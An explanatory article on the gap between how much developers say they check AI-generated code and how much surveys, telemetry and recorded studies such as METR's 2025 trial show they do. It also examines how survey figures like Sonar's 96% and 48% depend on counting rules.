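# How much developers say they check AI-generated code, and how much they do

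## What counts as checking AI-written code

AI coding tools write program code from a description in ordinary language, or continue code that a developer has begun. Their output is often right and sometimes wrong in ways that are hard to see, so somebody has to decide whether each piece of it is fit to use. In surveys, many developers answer that they do not fully trust such code, and many answer that they check it. Records of their work often point to lighter checking: half of the coding agents' pull requests in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) drew no review comments at all, against 37.9% of those by people. (A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that others can inspect before it joins the shared codebase. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and completes a programming task over many steps.)

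Whether the answers and the records contradict each other depends on what each of them counts as a check.

### From suggestion to merge

Suppose a developer, Ruth, wants the billing program she maintains to stop charging late fees when a payment falls due on a public holiday. An AI tool writes the change. A person can look at the change at several points before it is merged, meaning added to the shared codebase.

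The earliest check comes while the tool is still working. A code-completion tool shows a few words or lines in grey ahead of the developer's cursor, and the developer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. With an agent, the nearest equivalent is a permission prompt. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Accept-edits mode changes files in the working folder without a prompt, which suits developers who would rather review the result afterwards. In auto mode, a second AI model screens the actions in the developer's place, and recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in this mode by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts.

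Approving an agent's actions is different from reviewing its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code. Ruth could read every line of the late-fee change without learning what the agent did on her machine while writing it.

Once the tool has written the code, the developer can read it, usually as a diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes. She can also run it. In a billing program, for example, she might enter an invoice due on 25 December. Or she might run the test suite, a collection of small programs that each call some part of the code and compare the result with an expected one. The author check is any checking that the developer who prompted the tool does before she commits the code (records it in the project's version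 history).

Peer review comes next. Another person checks the change, usually on a pull request, before it is merged into the shared codebase. The reviewer reads the diff, may leave comments, and approves the change or sends it back.

Agents blur the line between author check and peer review. The Copilot agent on GitHub, a platform that hosts code, can push its own changes to a pull request and then request a review. Ruth may therefore first see the code in the pull request, where a colleague would normally review it. Her reading is still an author check in substance, even though the code has already been committed, and GitHub's rules largely treat it as one. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that where a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked for the work does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve. Automated workflows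 on such a pull request, which in many projects include the tests, also wait by default until a person lets them run.

That other approval can come from an AI. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let the company's AI reviewer submit approvals that count towards the requirement. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Anyone who counts approvals in a repository now has to check whether a person or an AI gave them.

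### What people mean by checking, and what it leaves behind

Developers can truthfully tell a survey that they check AI-written code while doing very different amounts of work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. One read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another looked over the method signatures (each routine's name and inputs) and queried any that seemed out of place. A third had agreed test cases with the agent beforehand and preferred to go through the test results, which were easier to review than the code.

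The same person may also check differently at different times. Programmers in *Grounded Copilot* (2022) triaged suggestions by quick "pattern matching" when they already knew what they wanted to write. When exploring an unfamiliar problem, they examined the details, ran the code on small inputs and looked up documentation.

The word "tested" can make a check sound more thorough than it was. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) sorted 527 written accounts by scientists who program, some of which included phrases such as "I tested the suggestion". In software engineering, testing can mean running a suite of prepared checks, but the scientists seemed mostly to mean that they had started the program and seen what happened. The researchers therefore classed such phrases as running the code, and kept the "test suite" label for accounts that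 clearly described one, for instance by mentioning unit tests. Written accounts can also leave checks out. The researchers credited people only with checks they had put into words, so a scientist who wrote of looking at a plot was credited with inspecting the plot but not with running the code, although the code must have run to produce it.

Records have the opposite problem, because they capture what developers did but leave researchers to guess why. Reading is especially hard to detect. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used an eye tracker to sample participants' gaze 60 times a second, and matched each gaze to the piece of code beneath it. A plug-in in the code editor logged scrolling, switching files, running the program and using the debugger. Without the eye tracker, the record would show only an open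 file and a pause, whether a developer was carefully reading a change that fit on one screen or had left the desk.

The telemetry of a commercial tool (the usage records it collects automatically) shows even less. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied the August 2022 version of Copilot, which logged when a suggestion appeared and whether the programmer accepted it, rejected it or browsed to an alternative. Because the log didn't show whether programmers had double-checked the code, the researchers had 21 of them watch recordings of their own sessions and label what they had been doing. The programmers marked 61 periods in which they had put off thinking about a suggestion. Typically they had accepted it intending to verify it afterwards, sometimes only because accepted code is shown in colour and is easier to read. They later edited 53% of the suggestions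 they had accepted in this way, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. An "accepted" entry in a log is therefore poor evidence of whether the programmer checked the suggestion, either before or after accepting it.

Repository records can also miss checks. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) warns that a pull request without recorded review activity may still have had human oversight, because maintainers can inspect it without leaving a comment. The table lists the traces each kind of check can leave.

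| Kind of check | Trace it may leave | What the trace cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion or approving an action | A log entry with a time | Whether the person read it before or after, or at all |
| Glancing over the changes | An open file, a little scrolling | Whether the person noticed anything |
| Reading line by line | Scrolling and pauses; gaze data in a laboratory | Whether the person understood the code |
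| Running the program by hand | A run command in the editor's log | Which result the person was looking for |
| Running a test suite | A report of passes and failures | Who wrote the tests, and what they leave uncovered |
| Peer review | A comment or an approval | How closely the reviewer read; whether others looked and kept silent |

### How agents changed what there is to check

Around 2023, developers who checked AI-written code were typically checking short completions. The suggestions that Mozannar and colleagues compared averaged roughly 70 characters, about a line of code. A programmer could read a suggestion of that length and then accept it within a few seconds.

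Coding agents, which spread in 2025 and 2026, work from a goal. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes how they plan the change, edit the files, run the code and its tests, and try again when something fails, all with much less involvement from the developer. The developer then checks a finished piece of work. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 closed pull requests by agents with 6,135 by people and found medians of 90 and 88 changed lines, a difference well within chance. By that measure, agents' changes are no bigger than people's, but the developer who asked for the change typed none of it and so approaches all of it as a reader.

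Developers also have to keep track of changes that spread over several files and sessions, monitor work in progress, and handle requests for approval, according to Wu and colleagues. Two developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed explained that corrections add more work. When an agent fixes one fault, it may alter other places too, so developers have to reread the whole change after every round of repair. So if Ruth says "I checked it", she could mean the first version of the late-fee change, the last one, or only the parts she had asked the agent to fix.

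### Two gaps

Stated distrust is a developer's answer when asked whether AI output is accurate or correct. Stated checking is a developer's answer when asked whether, or how often, they check AI-generated code. Both are self-reports. Wu and colleagues note that the frequencies in their questionnaire reflect respondents' perceptions rather than observed behaviour, and O'Brien and colleagues give a similar caution about their accounts.

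Observed checking is checking that a recording, a tool log or a repository record shows or is consistent with. The definition includes the second case because many records can only set limits on how much checking happened. If somebody merges a 90-line pull request twenty seconds after it opens, and nobody saw the code earlier, no one has read it line by line. If the pull request stays open for two days, somebody may have read it, but the record doesn't show whether anyone did.

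The attitude gap is the difference between stated distrust and stated checking. The reporting gap is the difference between stated checking and observed checking.

Ruth can have an attitude gap without a reporting gap, or the reverse. Suppose she accepts 20 AI-written changes into the billing program in a month, and a screen recording shows her reading the diff for eight of them. In a survey, she says she doesn't trust AI-generated code and reviews it less than half the time. She has an attitude gap because, by her own account, she accepts most of this code without reviewing it even though she distrusts it. She has no reporting gap because eight of 20 is less than half, as she said.

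Suppose the recording is the same and Ruth still says that she distrusts the code, but she now says that she always reviews it. Her two answers are consistent, so the attitude gap is gone, but the reporting gap is now 12 changes out of 20. This doesn't mean she is lying. Perhaps she ran the tests on the other 12 and thinks of that as reviewing. Some of the gap would then come from the wording of the question and from what the researchers chose to count on the recording.

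Developers may also check more than their trust in the tool or their own answers suggest. A developer who trusts the tool may still read every diff because their employer insists on it, and one who reports checking "sometimes" may check nearly always.

A survey alone can reveal an attitude gap but not a reporting gap, because it doesn't record what developers did. Finding a reporting gap requires comparing developers' answers with a record of the same kind of check, preferably by the same people on the same work.

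### Checking without finding the error

None of these terms implies that the checking is effective. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines verification as a user's ability to assess whether an agent's output is correct with respect to the task. Developers can check code without having that ability. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. Researchers would class this as thorough checking whether they used a survey or a screen recording. Research cited in *Looks Fine to Me* found that developers can struggle to tell correct from incorrect AI output while staying sure of their judgement, so their confidence doesn't reveal the problem either.

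Running tests can also miss errors. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* notes that developers rarely write a test suite before they prompt the tool, and the tests tend to be written along with the code. If the agent misunderstands Ruth and uses the date she sent the invoice instead of the date the payment was due, it may well make the same mistake in the test, which will then pass. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines a related failure, in which AI-written repairs pass the available functional checks but remain insecure.

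People can leave many bugs in AI-written code even when they are definitely checking it. In a laboratory study, Tang and colleagues asked 28 participants, mostly students, to validate and repair Copilot's code in three small Java projects that contained 12 known bugs. Those who knew that the code came from an AI tool fixed 58% of the bugs on average, and those who did not know fixed 45%. Fixing a bug is harder than spotting it, and the participants had 20 minutes for each project, in code they had never seen before. Experienced developers working on their own systems may well do better.

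## What developers say in surveys, 2023 to 2026

Most figures on how much developers say they distrust and check AI-generated code come from online surveys. A website for programmers runs one of the largest, and companies that sell tools for testing, reviewing or monitoring code paid for many of the others. In a widely quoted survey, Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, reported that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code but only 48% always check it. The gap between those numbers depends heavily on how Sonar counted the answers.

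### Trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has asked about AI tools in its yearly survey since 2023. The 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of what AI tools produce, down from 43% in 2024. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46% over the same year, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). By subtraction, about a fifth of respondents in 2025 neither trusted nor distrusted it, so the share who did not say they trusted it was 67%.

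The question covers more than code. Stack Overflow (2025) refers in its press release to "the accuracy of the output from AI tools", which would include explanations and answers to technical questions. The Decoder narrows this to AI-generated code in its article. A developer who has caught a chatbot giving wrong database advice could distrust AI output in general and still be fairly comfortable with a one-line completion.

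Stack Overflow's publicity has also put trust in 2025 at 29% instead of 33%. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, used similar round numbers in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, where he said about 30% trusted AI output, down from about 40% the year before. In both years the lower figure is some three or four points below the survey's own. The most likely explanation, inferred from the arithmetic, is that the lower figures count people who "somewhat trust" AI output but not those who "highly trust" it. If the second group were about 3% in each year, that would produce the difference. Either pair of figures gives a fall of ten or eleven points, but comparing the survey's 43% for 2024 with the publicity's 29% for 2025 gives a fall of fourteen.

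Stack Overflow's 2026 survey ran from June to August and covered 30,903 people in 169 countries, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026). Nearly half said they trust AI when they can verify its work, and 6.6% said they trust it for important decisions, according to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026). When developers judge AI-generated code or technical answers, 78.7% of respondents said, it is important or very important for AI tools to name their sources.

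These results aren't comparable with the earlier ones. A developer can think AI output is usually accurate and still refuse to trust it with an important decision, so 6.6% in 2026 doesn't represent a fall from 33% in 2025. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* nevertheless describes "growing distrust" in AI. Stack Overflow changed other parts of the questionnaire too. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the survey no longer asks respondents whether they are developers by profession. For 2026, Our World in Data had to substitute people who create code as a primary part of their job. Even if the trust question had stayed the same, the 2026 results for professional developers would cover a differently defined group from the earlier results.

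The 2026 answer about verification shows that some developers trust AI when they can verify its work, but not how often they verify it. Ruth, who maintains the billing program, could truthfully give that answer because her project has a good test suite that she can run at any time. Having the tests might reassure her so much that she seldom runs them. Chandrasekar told TechRadar that developers' scepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard". Scepticism is only a safeguard if sceptical developers check the code, and the answers on trust don't show whether they do.

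DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, also surveyed developers in 2025. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that respondents rated how much they had relied on AI at work over the previous three months, and then how much they had relied on it for particular tasks, including code review. A high rating for code review means that the respondent relied heavily on AI to review code, whether a person or an AI had written it. The rating does not measure how closely people review AI-generated code.

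Some surveys have found trust rising. Checksum (2026), which sells automated testing, surveyed 105 engineering leaders, and 78.1% said they trusted AI-generated code more than they did a year earlier. This is compatible with Stack Overflow's results, because Checksum asked how leaders' trust had changed, and the 78.1% can include leaders who still distrust the code but less than before. The two surveys also had different respondents and took place about a year apart, while the tools were improving quickly.

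Trust also seems to vary with how often people use AI. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller survey in which 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. People may come to trust the tools through practice, or those who distrust them may use them less. Either way, an average for "developers" depends partly on how many heavy users answered.

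### Sonar's 96% and 48%

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) asked the same people about trust and about checking, so it is the most useful of these surveys for measuring the gap between the two. Its online questionnaire ran throughout October 2025 and received 1,149 responses. The respondents worked in technology roles in many countries, wrote code or managed developers, and had used AI in their job within the past year. They rated how far they agreed with a list of statements, including "I trust that AI code is functionally correct" and "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it".

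| Answer | Trusts that AI code is functionally correct | Always checks AI code before committing |
|---|---|---|
| Completely agree | 4% | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 25% | 27% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 23% | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 31% | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 17% | 3% |

The order of the four larger shares in the trust column is the most likely reading of Sonar's chart, and it matches the order of answers in the report's other agreement charts. In any other order, the top two answers on trust would total between 21% and 35% instead of 29%, changing the results below by at most eight points.

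In its headline, Sonar counts only the strongest answer on the scale as a yes, a method called top-box coding. When asked whether AI code is correct, 4% chose the strongest answer, "completely agree". Sonar's 96% is everyone else, including the 25% who somewhat agreed and the 23% who took neither side. Top-box coding also counts the 27% who somewhat agreed that they always check as not always checking. It therefore makes distrust look larger and checking look smaller, which widens the gap between them.

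If the top two answers are counted as agreement instead, 29% trust AI code and 71% do not say they trust it, while 75% say they always check. The next table shows the attitude gap under different counting rules.

| Rule for counting | Distrust | Checking | Attitude gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "completely agree" counts, on both statements (Sonar's rule) | 96% | 48% | 48 points |
| Top two answers count on trust, only "completely agree" on checking | 71% | 48% | 23 points |
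| Top two answers count on both statements | 71% | 75% | −4 points |
| Only disagreement counts as distrust, top two answers count as checking | 48% | 75% | −27 points |

A negative gap means that more people say they check than express distrust. The same 1,149 sets of answers can therefore support either the claim that developers check far less than their distrust would warrant or the claim that they check somewhat more.

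Sonar's grouping of answers is hardest to defend on the trust question. Its 96% includes everyone who did not "completely agree" that AI code is functionally correct, even those who somewhat agreed. Complete agreement is a very strong claim about all the code the tools produce, and many programmers would probably hesitate to make it about a colleague's code or their own. People who somewhat agree have expressed trust with a reservation. Calling them distrustful stretches the word, and Sonar stretches it further by writing that they "have a hard time trusting" the code.

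Sonar has a better argument on checking, because "always" does not come in degrees. If Ruth checks 19 of her 20 AI-written changes, she does not always check, and strictly speaking she should disagree with the statement that she does. In practice she may well tick "somewhat agree", meaning that she nearly always checks. The 27% who gave that answer probably include many people like her, along with some who check much less. It would be plainly wrong to count them as people who don't check, though saying that they always check would be generous.

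The second row of the table is therefore the fairest reading of what Sonar asked, and it leaves a gap of 23 points. Since 71% of respondents did not say they trust AI code and 52% did not completely agree that they always check it, at least 23% must belong to both groups (71 + 52 − 100). If "somewhat agree" counts as checking, only 25% do not claim to check, and the share who also did not say they trust the code could be anything from zero to 25%. Only a cross-tabulation of each person's answers to both statements could narrow that range. The attitude gap thus consists of a minority of developers, perhaps a quarter, who do not claim to check AI code, and a larger number who say they check it most of the time.

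Another problem affects every rule in the table. Sonar's statement covers only checks made *before committing*, so developers who first read an agent's code in the pull request should disagree with it, however careful they are. In October 2025, 25% of the respondents said that their team or company used agents regularly, and another 39% said that it had experimented with them, so some of those who didn't completely agree may have meant that they check code after committing it. Those who agreed, on the other hand, may have counted a quick glance or an automated scan as a check. Among 799 respondents who answered a question about static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, 57% said that their team or company used them on AI-generated code.

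Sonar reports that 95% of developers in the same survey spend at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% call that effort moderate or substantial. Only 14% disagreed, somewhat or completely, with the statement that they always check. These answers make it unlikely that half of developers let AI code through unexamined.

As Sonar's survey figures spread, some accounts dropped the qualifiers "fully" and "always". A post in Sonar's own user community kept both, reporting that 96% "don't fully trust" the code and that 48% say they "always check" it. The headline of the press release from Sonar (2026) dropped "always", which turned 48% into the share of developers who verify AI output at all. BetaNews' *Developers don’t trust AI-generated code* (2026) dropped "fully" and reported that 96% do not trust the code to be functionally correct. The headline of ITPro's *So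 much for ‘trust but verify’* claimed that nearly half of developers "don't check AI-generated code" and that 38% put this down to the longer time it takes. In Sonar's survey, the 38% were answering a separate question about whether AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code.

Sonar published a second survey in November 2026. NewsBreak's *AI-Generated Code Outpaces Developers’ Ability to Verify It, Sonar Report Finds* reports Sonar's estimate that AI now generates or significantly assists with 65% of the code developers commit, up from 42% a year earlier. Respondents in October 2025 had not expected to reach 65% until 2027. A developer who commits as much code as before and means to check all the AI-written part would now have about 50% more to check. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* gives as its main result on checking that 76% of developers can't verify AI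 code fast enough. That figure can't be compared with the earlier 48% because it measures whether developers can keep up, and both someone who checks everything but falls behind and someone who has given up and merges unread code would count towards it.

### What teams say they review

In several surveys from 2026, respondents described the habits of their team or company instead of how they handle their own code. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey, as Kerner (2026) points out in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*.

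Among LeadDev's respondents, 82% said that people still manually review most or all of the AI-generated code where they work, the highest figure for checking in any of these surveys. When asked how well the reviewers understand what they read, 58% said that reviewers grasp the general intent of the code without following all the details, and 11% said that they mainly check whether it runs and passes automated tests, according to Inc. Russia. If the 82% and the 58% share the same base, at least 40% of respondents said both that people review most or all of the AI-generated code and that the reviewers don't follow all the details.

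Much of the difference between surveys could therefore come from how thorough a check respondents had in mind. Thoroughness also varied widely in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Only 26% of LeadDev's respondents were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Kerner also reports that 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote. This is compatible with the 82%, because a change can have both an AI and a human review, but the figures don't show which review is the careful one.

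A survey by TestMu AI, a software-testing company, found a much lower figure for manual review. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (2026) reports that 55% of the surveyed teams use manual review for AI-written code, 51% pass the code to a dedicated quality-assurance team, and 41% run automated checks before merging. These shares overlap because a team may use all three methods. They are shares of teams that use a method, whereas LeadDev's 82% is about how much of the code gets a manual review. A team that manually reviews one risky change a month could count toward TestMu's 55% but would not count toward LeadDev's 82%.

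In TestMu's survey, 81% of teams had merged AI-generated code that they did not fully understand. A team counts if it has done so even once, and teams could say the same of much human-written code. TechRadar adds that teams that use a second AI model to grade the code ship code they don't understand "at a greater rate", 29% against 15% for other teams. Both shares are far below 81%, so they must count something narrower, such as teams that do it regularly. Teams with more AI code than they can read have a good reason to bring in an AI grader, and they would have shipped more code they didn't understand even without one, so the difference does not show that AI grading makes people careless.

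New Relic, which sells software monitoring tools, surveyed leaders at American technology companies. Most said their teams often ship AI-generated code to production without checking it line by line. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) gives neither the exact share nor the number of people surveyed, so the finding is weak evidence on its own. It can still be consistent with LeadDev's 82%, because reviewers who read only for the general intent of a change have reviewed it manually but not line by line. Together, the two results suggest that partial reading is common, which a yes-or-no question about checking would not show.

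In two other surveys, most developers say they spend more time checking AI output. JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report. IT之家's summary, *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), reports that 58% say they have to spend more time reviewing AI-generated code and other AI output, and 42% spend more time correcting or rewriting it. BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, surveyed 705 developers in August 2026, and Inc. Russia reports that 67% said they spend more time checking AI output. In the same survey, the share of developers who use AI for at least half of their code rose from 12% to 42% in a year.

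Developers can spend more time reviewing code without reviewing it more thoroughly. Suppose Ruth used to receive five AI-written changes a week and spent 20 minutes on each. Now she receives 20 and spends 10 minutes on each. Her weekly review time has doubled from 100 minutes to 200, so she would be right to tell JetBrains that it has gone up, even though she spends half as long on each change.

The table lists the main surveys. "No figure" means that the published results include no measure of how often or how much developers check AI-generated code.

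| Survey | Sponsor or publisher | When | Who answered | On trust or understanding | On checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | Programmers' website | 29 May to 23 June 2025 | 49,009 responses | 33% trust the accuracy of AI output, 46% distrust it | No figure |
| Sonar, 2026 report | Seller of code-checking software | October 2025 | 1,149 developers and managers who use AI | 4% completely and 25% somewhat agree that AI code is correct | 48% completely and 27% somewhat agree that they always check before committing |
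| New Relic, 2026 | Seller of monitoring software | Reported June 2026 | Leaders at US technology companies | Leaders rate AI code above their own staff's | Most often ship AI code without checking it line by line |
| Checksum, 2026 | Seller of automated testing | Published July 2026 | 105 engineering leaders | 78.1% trust AI code more than a year ago | 64.8% say AI code needs more review time than human code |
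| Stack Overflow, 2026 | Programmers' website | June to August 2026 | 30,903 people | Nearly half trust AI when they can verify its work, 6.6% for important decisions | No figure |
| BairesDev, 2026 | Outsourcing company | August 2026 | 705 developers | | 67% spend more time checking |
| LeadDev, 2026 | CodeRabbit, seller of an AI reviewer | Reported November 2026 | 377 engineers and leaders | 26% very confident they understand AI code as well as human code | 82% say people manually review most or all AI code |
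| TestMu, 2026 | Testing company | Reported November 2026 | Software teams | 81% have merged AI code they did not fully understand | 55% use manual review, 41% automated checks before merging |
| Sonar, 2027 report | Seller of code-checking software | Published November 2026 | Developers | | 76% can't verify AI code fast enough |
| JetBrains, 2026 | Maker of programming tools | Published November 2026 | 28,945 developers | | 58% spend more time reviewing AI output |

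### Who answered, and who paid

Large samples make these results look more exact than they are. With random samples of all developers, the margin of error would be about three points either way for Sonar's 48% (1,149 respondents), about eight points for Checksum's 78.1% (105 respondents), and about half a point for Stack Overflow's 2025 trust figures. But an open online survey doesn't select respondents at random, so these margins may not hold.

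Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data explains, and anyone can take part. Frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see it. They may also trust AI less than other developers do, since people who are happy to ask a chatbot have less need for a site where programmers answer each other's questions. If so, the survey would overstate distrust, and measured trust would fall from year to year as satisfied AI users left the site, even if nobody changed their mind. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. The bias could also run the other way in some groups, because developers who are tired of AI may not want to fill in another questionnaire about it.

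Most of the surveys that give a figure on checking are sponsored by companies whose products are more attractive if checking is a problem. Almost all the leaders New Relic surveyed supported the kind of monitoring it sells. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that "review is the only gate left" in software development. TestMu's chief executive recommended validating an AI model's output with a system independent of the model, and said the teams in his survey that already do this see fewer defects. A chapter of Sonar's report presents its main product, SonarQube, as the essential verification layer for AI code, and Sonar says on its website that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to experience outages caused by AI-generated code. That comparison is based on customers' own reports, and companies that buy such a product may have been more careful to begin with.

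It is hard to tell whether such interests would push a figure for checking up or down, because a sponsor can use a low figure to suggest danger and a high one to suggest drudgery that a tool could take over. Sonar's report makes both arguments, the first with the 48% who always check and the second with the 95% who spend effort on reviewing and correcting. A sponsor can get a useful headline without tampering with any answers, because it chooses the statements, the cut-off on the scale and the number that goes at the top of the press release. Sonar did at least publish the full spread of answers, so anyone can redo the calculation. The public accounts of New Relic's and TestMu's surveys give much less detail.

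Stack Overflow also has an interest, although it sells no code-checking tool. It has a large store of human-written answers, so it benefits if people believe that AI output needs a trustworthy source behind it. Its chief executive argued in the McKinsey interview that the value of AI tools depends on the quality of the information they use.

Another weakness is that many respondents were describing other people's work. Checksum and New Relic surveyed leaders, and LeadDev's sample mixed leaders with engineers. Ruth's manager knows whether the company has a rule about reviewing AI code (in an earlier LeadDev report, 57% of organisations required full manual review), but he may not know whether Ruth read the late-fee change line by line or only glanced at it before approving it. When he answers that people review most AI code, he is probably reporting the rule or what he hopes happens. Sonar's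 two statements are better here because they are in the first person, although its sample also included managers of developers, some of whom may commit little code themselves.

The surveys can't yet show whether developers say they check AI-generated code more or less than they did in 2023. Stack Overflow asked about trust each year but had no matching question on checking, and in 2026 it asked new questions about trust. LeadDev, TestMu and New Relic each worded their questions differently and surveyed different people. Measuring a trend would require putting the same statement to similarly recruited developers in at least two years and publishing the full scale of answers each time. The statement would also have to fit how developers now work. "Before committing it" made sense when developers made the commits themselves, but for code from an agent, "before merging it" would capture more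 of the checking.

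## Studies that both questioned and observed developers

A survey of one group of developers and a log of another group's work can differ even if everyone answered honestly. The surveyed developers may be more careful, or their employers may require reviews. Researchers can rule out such differences by questioning and recording the same developers doing the same work. If the answers and the recording still differ, either the developers and researchers define checking differently, the recording missed some of the checking, or the developers' answers are wrong.

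Few studies allow a comparison between how much developers say they check AI-generated code and how much they do. Labelling recordings of people at work takes many hours, and the researchers who have done it mostly wanted to know whether AI saves time or how people use it, so they seldom asked participants how much they check. The clearest exception is a 2025 trial in which METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, recorded developers' screens and later asked the same developers how closely they had read the AI's code. Other studies, including one from 2026, used only parts of this design.

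### METR's trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, and chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

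Afterwards, the developers filled in a survey about how they had read the AI-generated code they included in their work. They could answer that they only checked its outputs without reading it, typically skimmed it, or typically read every line. Three quarters said they typically read every line, which would be 12 of the 16 if everyone responded.

Becker and colleagues summarise this as 75% of developers reading every line of AI-generated code, but the developers agreed to a weaker statement. The answer they chose included the word "typically", which allows exceptions, and covered only the AI code they *used*. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, so a developer could truthfully choose this answer even if they had only glanced at much of the AI's output before rejecting it.

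METR paid people who could program to watch 143 hours of recordings and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. The researchers then dropped recordings that had broken video, showed forbidden use of AI, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. This left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours. In the 44 where developers were free to use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

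Whether 9% is enough time to read every line depends on how much AI code there was. The 74 recordings average 68 minutes (84 hours divided by 74), so 9% is about six minutes, or about eleven minutes for a two-hour task. Developers spent some of that time tidying code and reading suggestions they then rejected, so the table also shows how many lines a developer could read in half of it.

| Reading pace | 68-minute recording, all of the 9% | 68-minute recording, half of it | Two-hour task, all of the 9% | Two-hour task, half of it |
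|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds a line | 184 lines | 92 lines | 324 lines | 162 lines |
| 5 seconds a line | 74 lines | 37 lines | 130 lines | 65 lines |
| 10 seconds a line | 37 lines | 18 lines | 65 lines | 32 lines |

A developer who took 30 or 40 lines from the AI in a two-hour task had time to read each one with some care. At 90 lines, about the median size of an agent's pull request, the developer would have three and a half to seven seconds a line. That is fast but believable for people who know the project well, especially if much of the code is routine. At 300 lines, they would have about two seconds a line at most, which is closer to skimming. Fixes to mature software are often small, so the first two cases seem more likely for this group, and the two figures are probably compatible.

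The 9% also leaves out some checking. Under METR's labelling instructions, looking at diffs counted as miscellaneous version-control work, and running tests or trying out the program counted as testing. Most of the developers also used AI autocomplete, and a viewer who saw a developer mostly typing would label the whole stretch as writing code, even if they paused to read a suggestion. In about a sixth of the 44 recordings, the developer used no AI. If the 9% is an average over all 44, the share in the recordings where the developer did use AI was about 11%.

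The 75% and the 9% are also both results for the whole group. The 12 developers who said they read every line may have spent 12% of their time on it and the other four almost none, or all 16 may have spent about the same share. Comparing each developer's answer with their own recordings would show which, but the published analysis doesn't do this. The trial therefore shows no sign of a reporting gap, though it could easily have missed a moderate one.

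### Why misjudging speed is different

The trial became well known for another mismatch between what developers believed and what happened. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. A participant's account on domenic.me gives a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 2% to 40% longer.

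Developers who were so wrong about their speed may still be right about how much they checked. To judge how much time AI saved, they have to imagine how long the same task would have taken without it, but they can report whether they read the code by recalling what they did.

The trial also suggests that the developers were fairly good at reporting what they had done. They tracked how long they worked on each task, and METR could compare these reports with the recordings. On the same set of tasks, the reported times showed a slowdown of 24% and the recording lengths showed 25%. The developers could also tell in advance which tasks would take longer. For tasks with AI, the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect relation.

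Those results don't prove that the developers' answers about reading were accurate. The developers had logged their time task by task, but they were asked about reading only once, after all the tasks, and had to sum up weeks of work by choosing one of three phrases. One of the phrases also sounded more conscientious than the others.

The mistake about speed is a better reason to doubt answers that involve a comparison. The 58% of developers in the JetBrains survey who said they have to spend more time reviewing AI output had to compare their present work with a past or imagined version of it, and METR's developers were bad at that kind of judgement.

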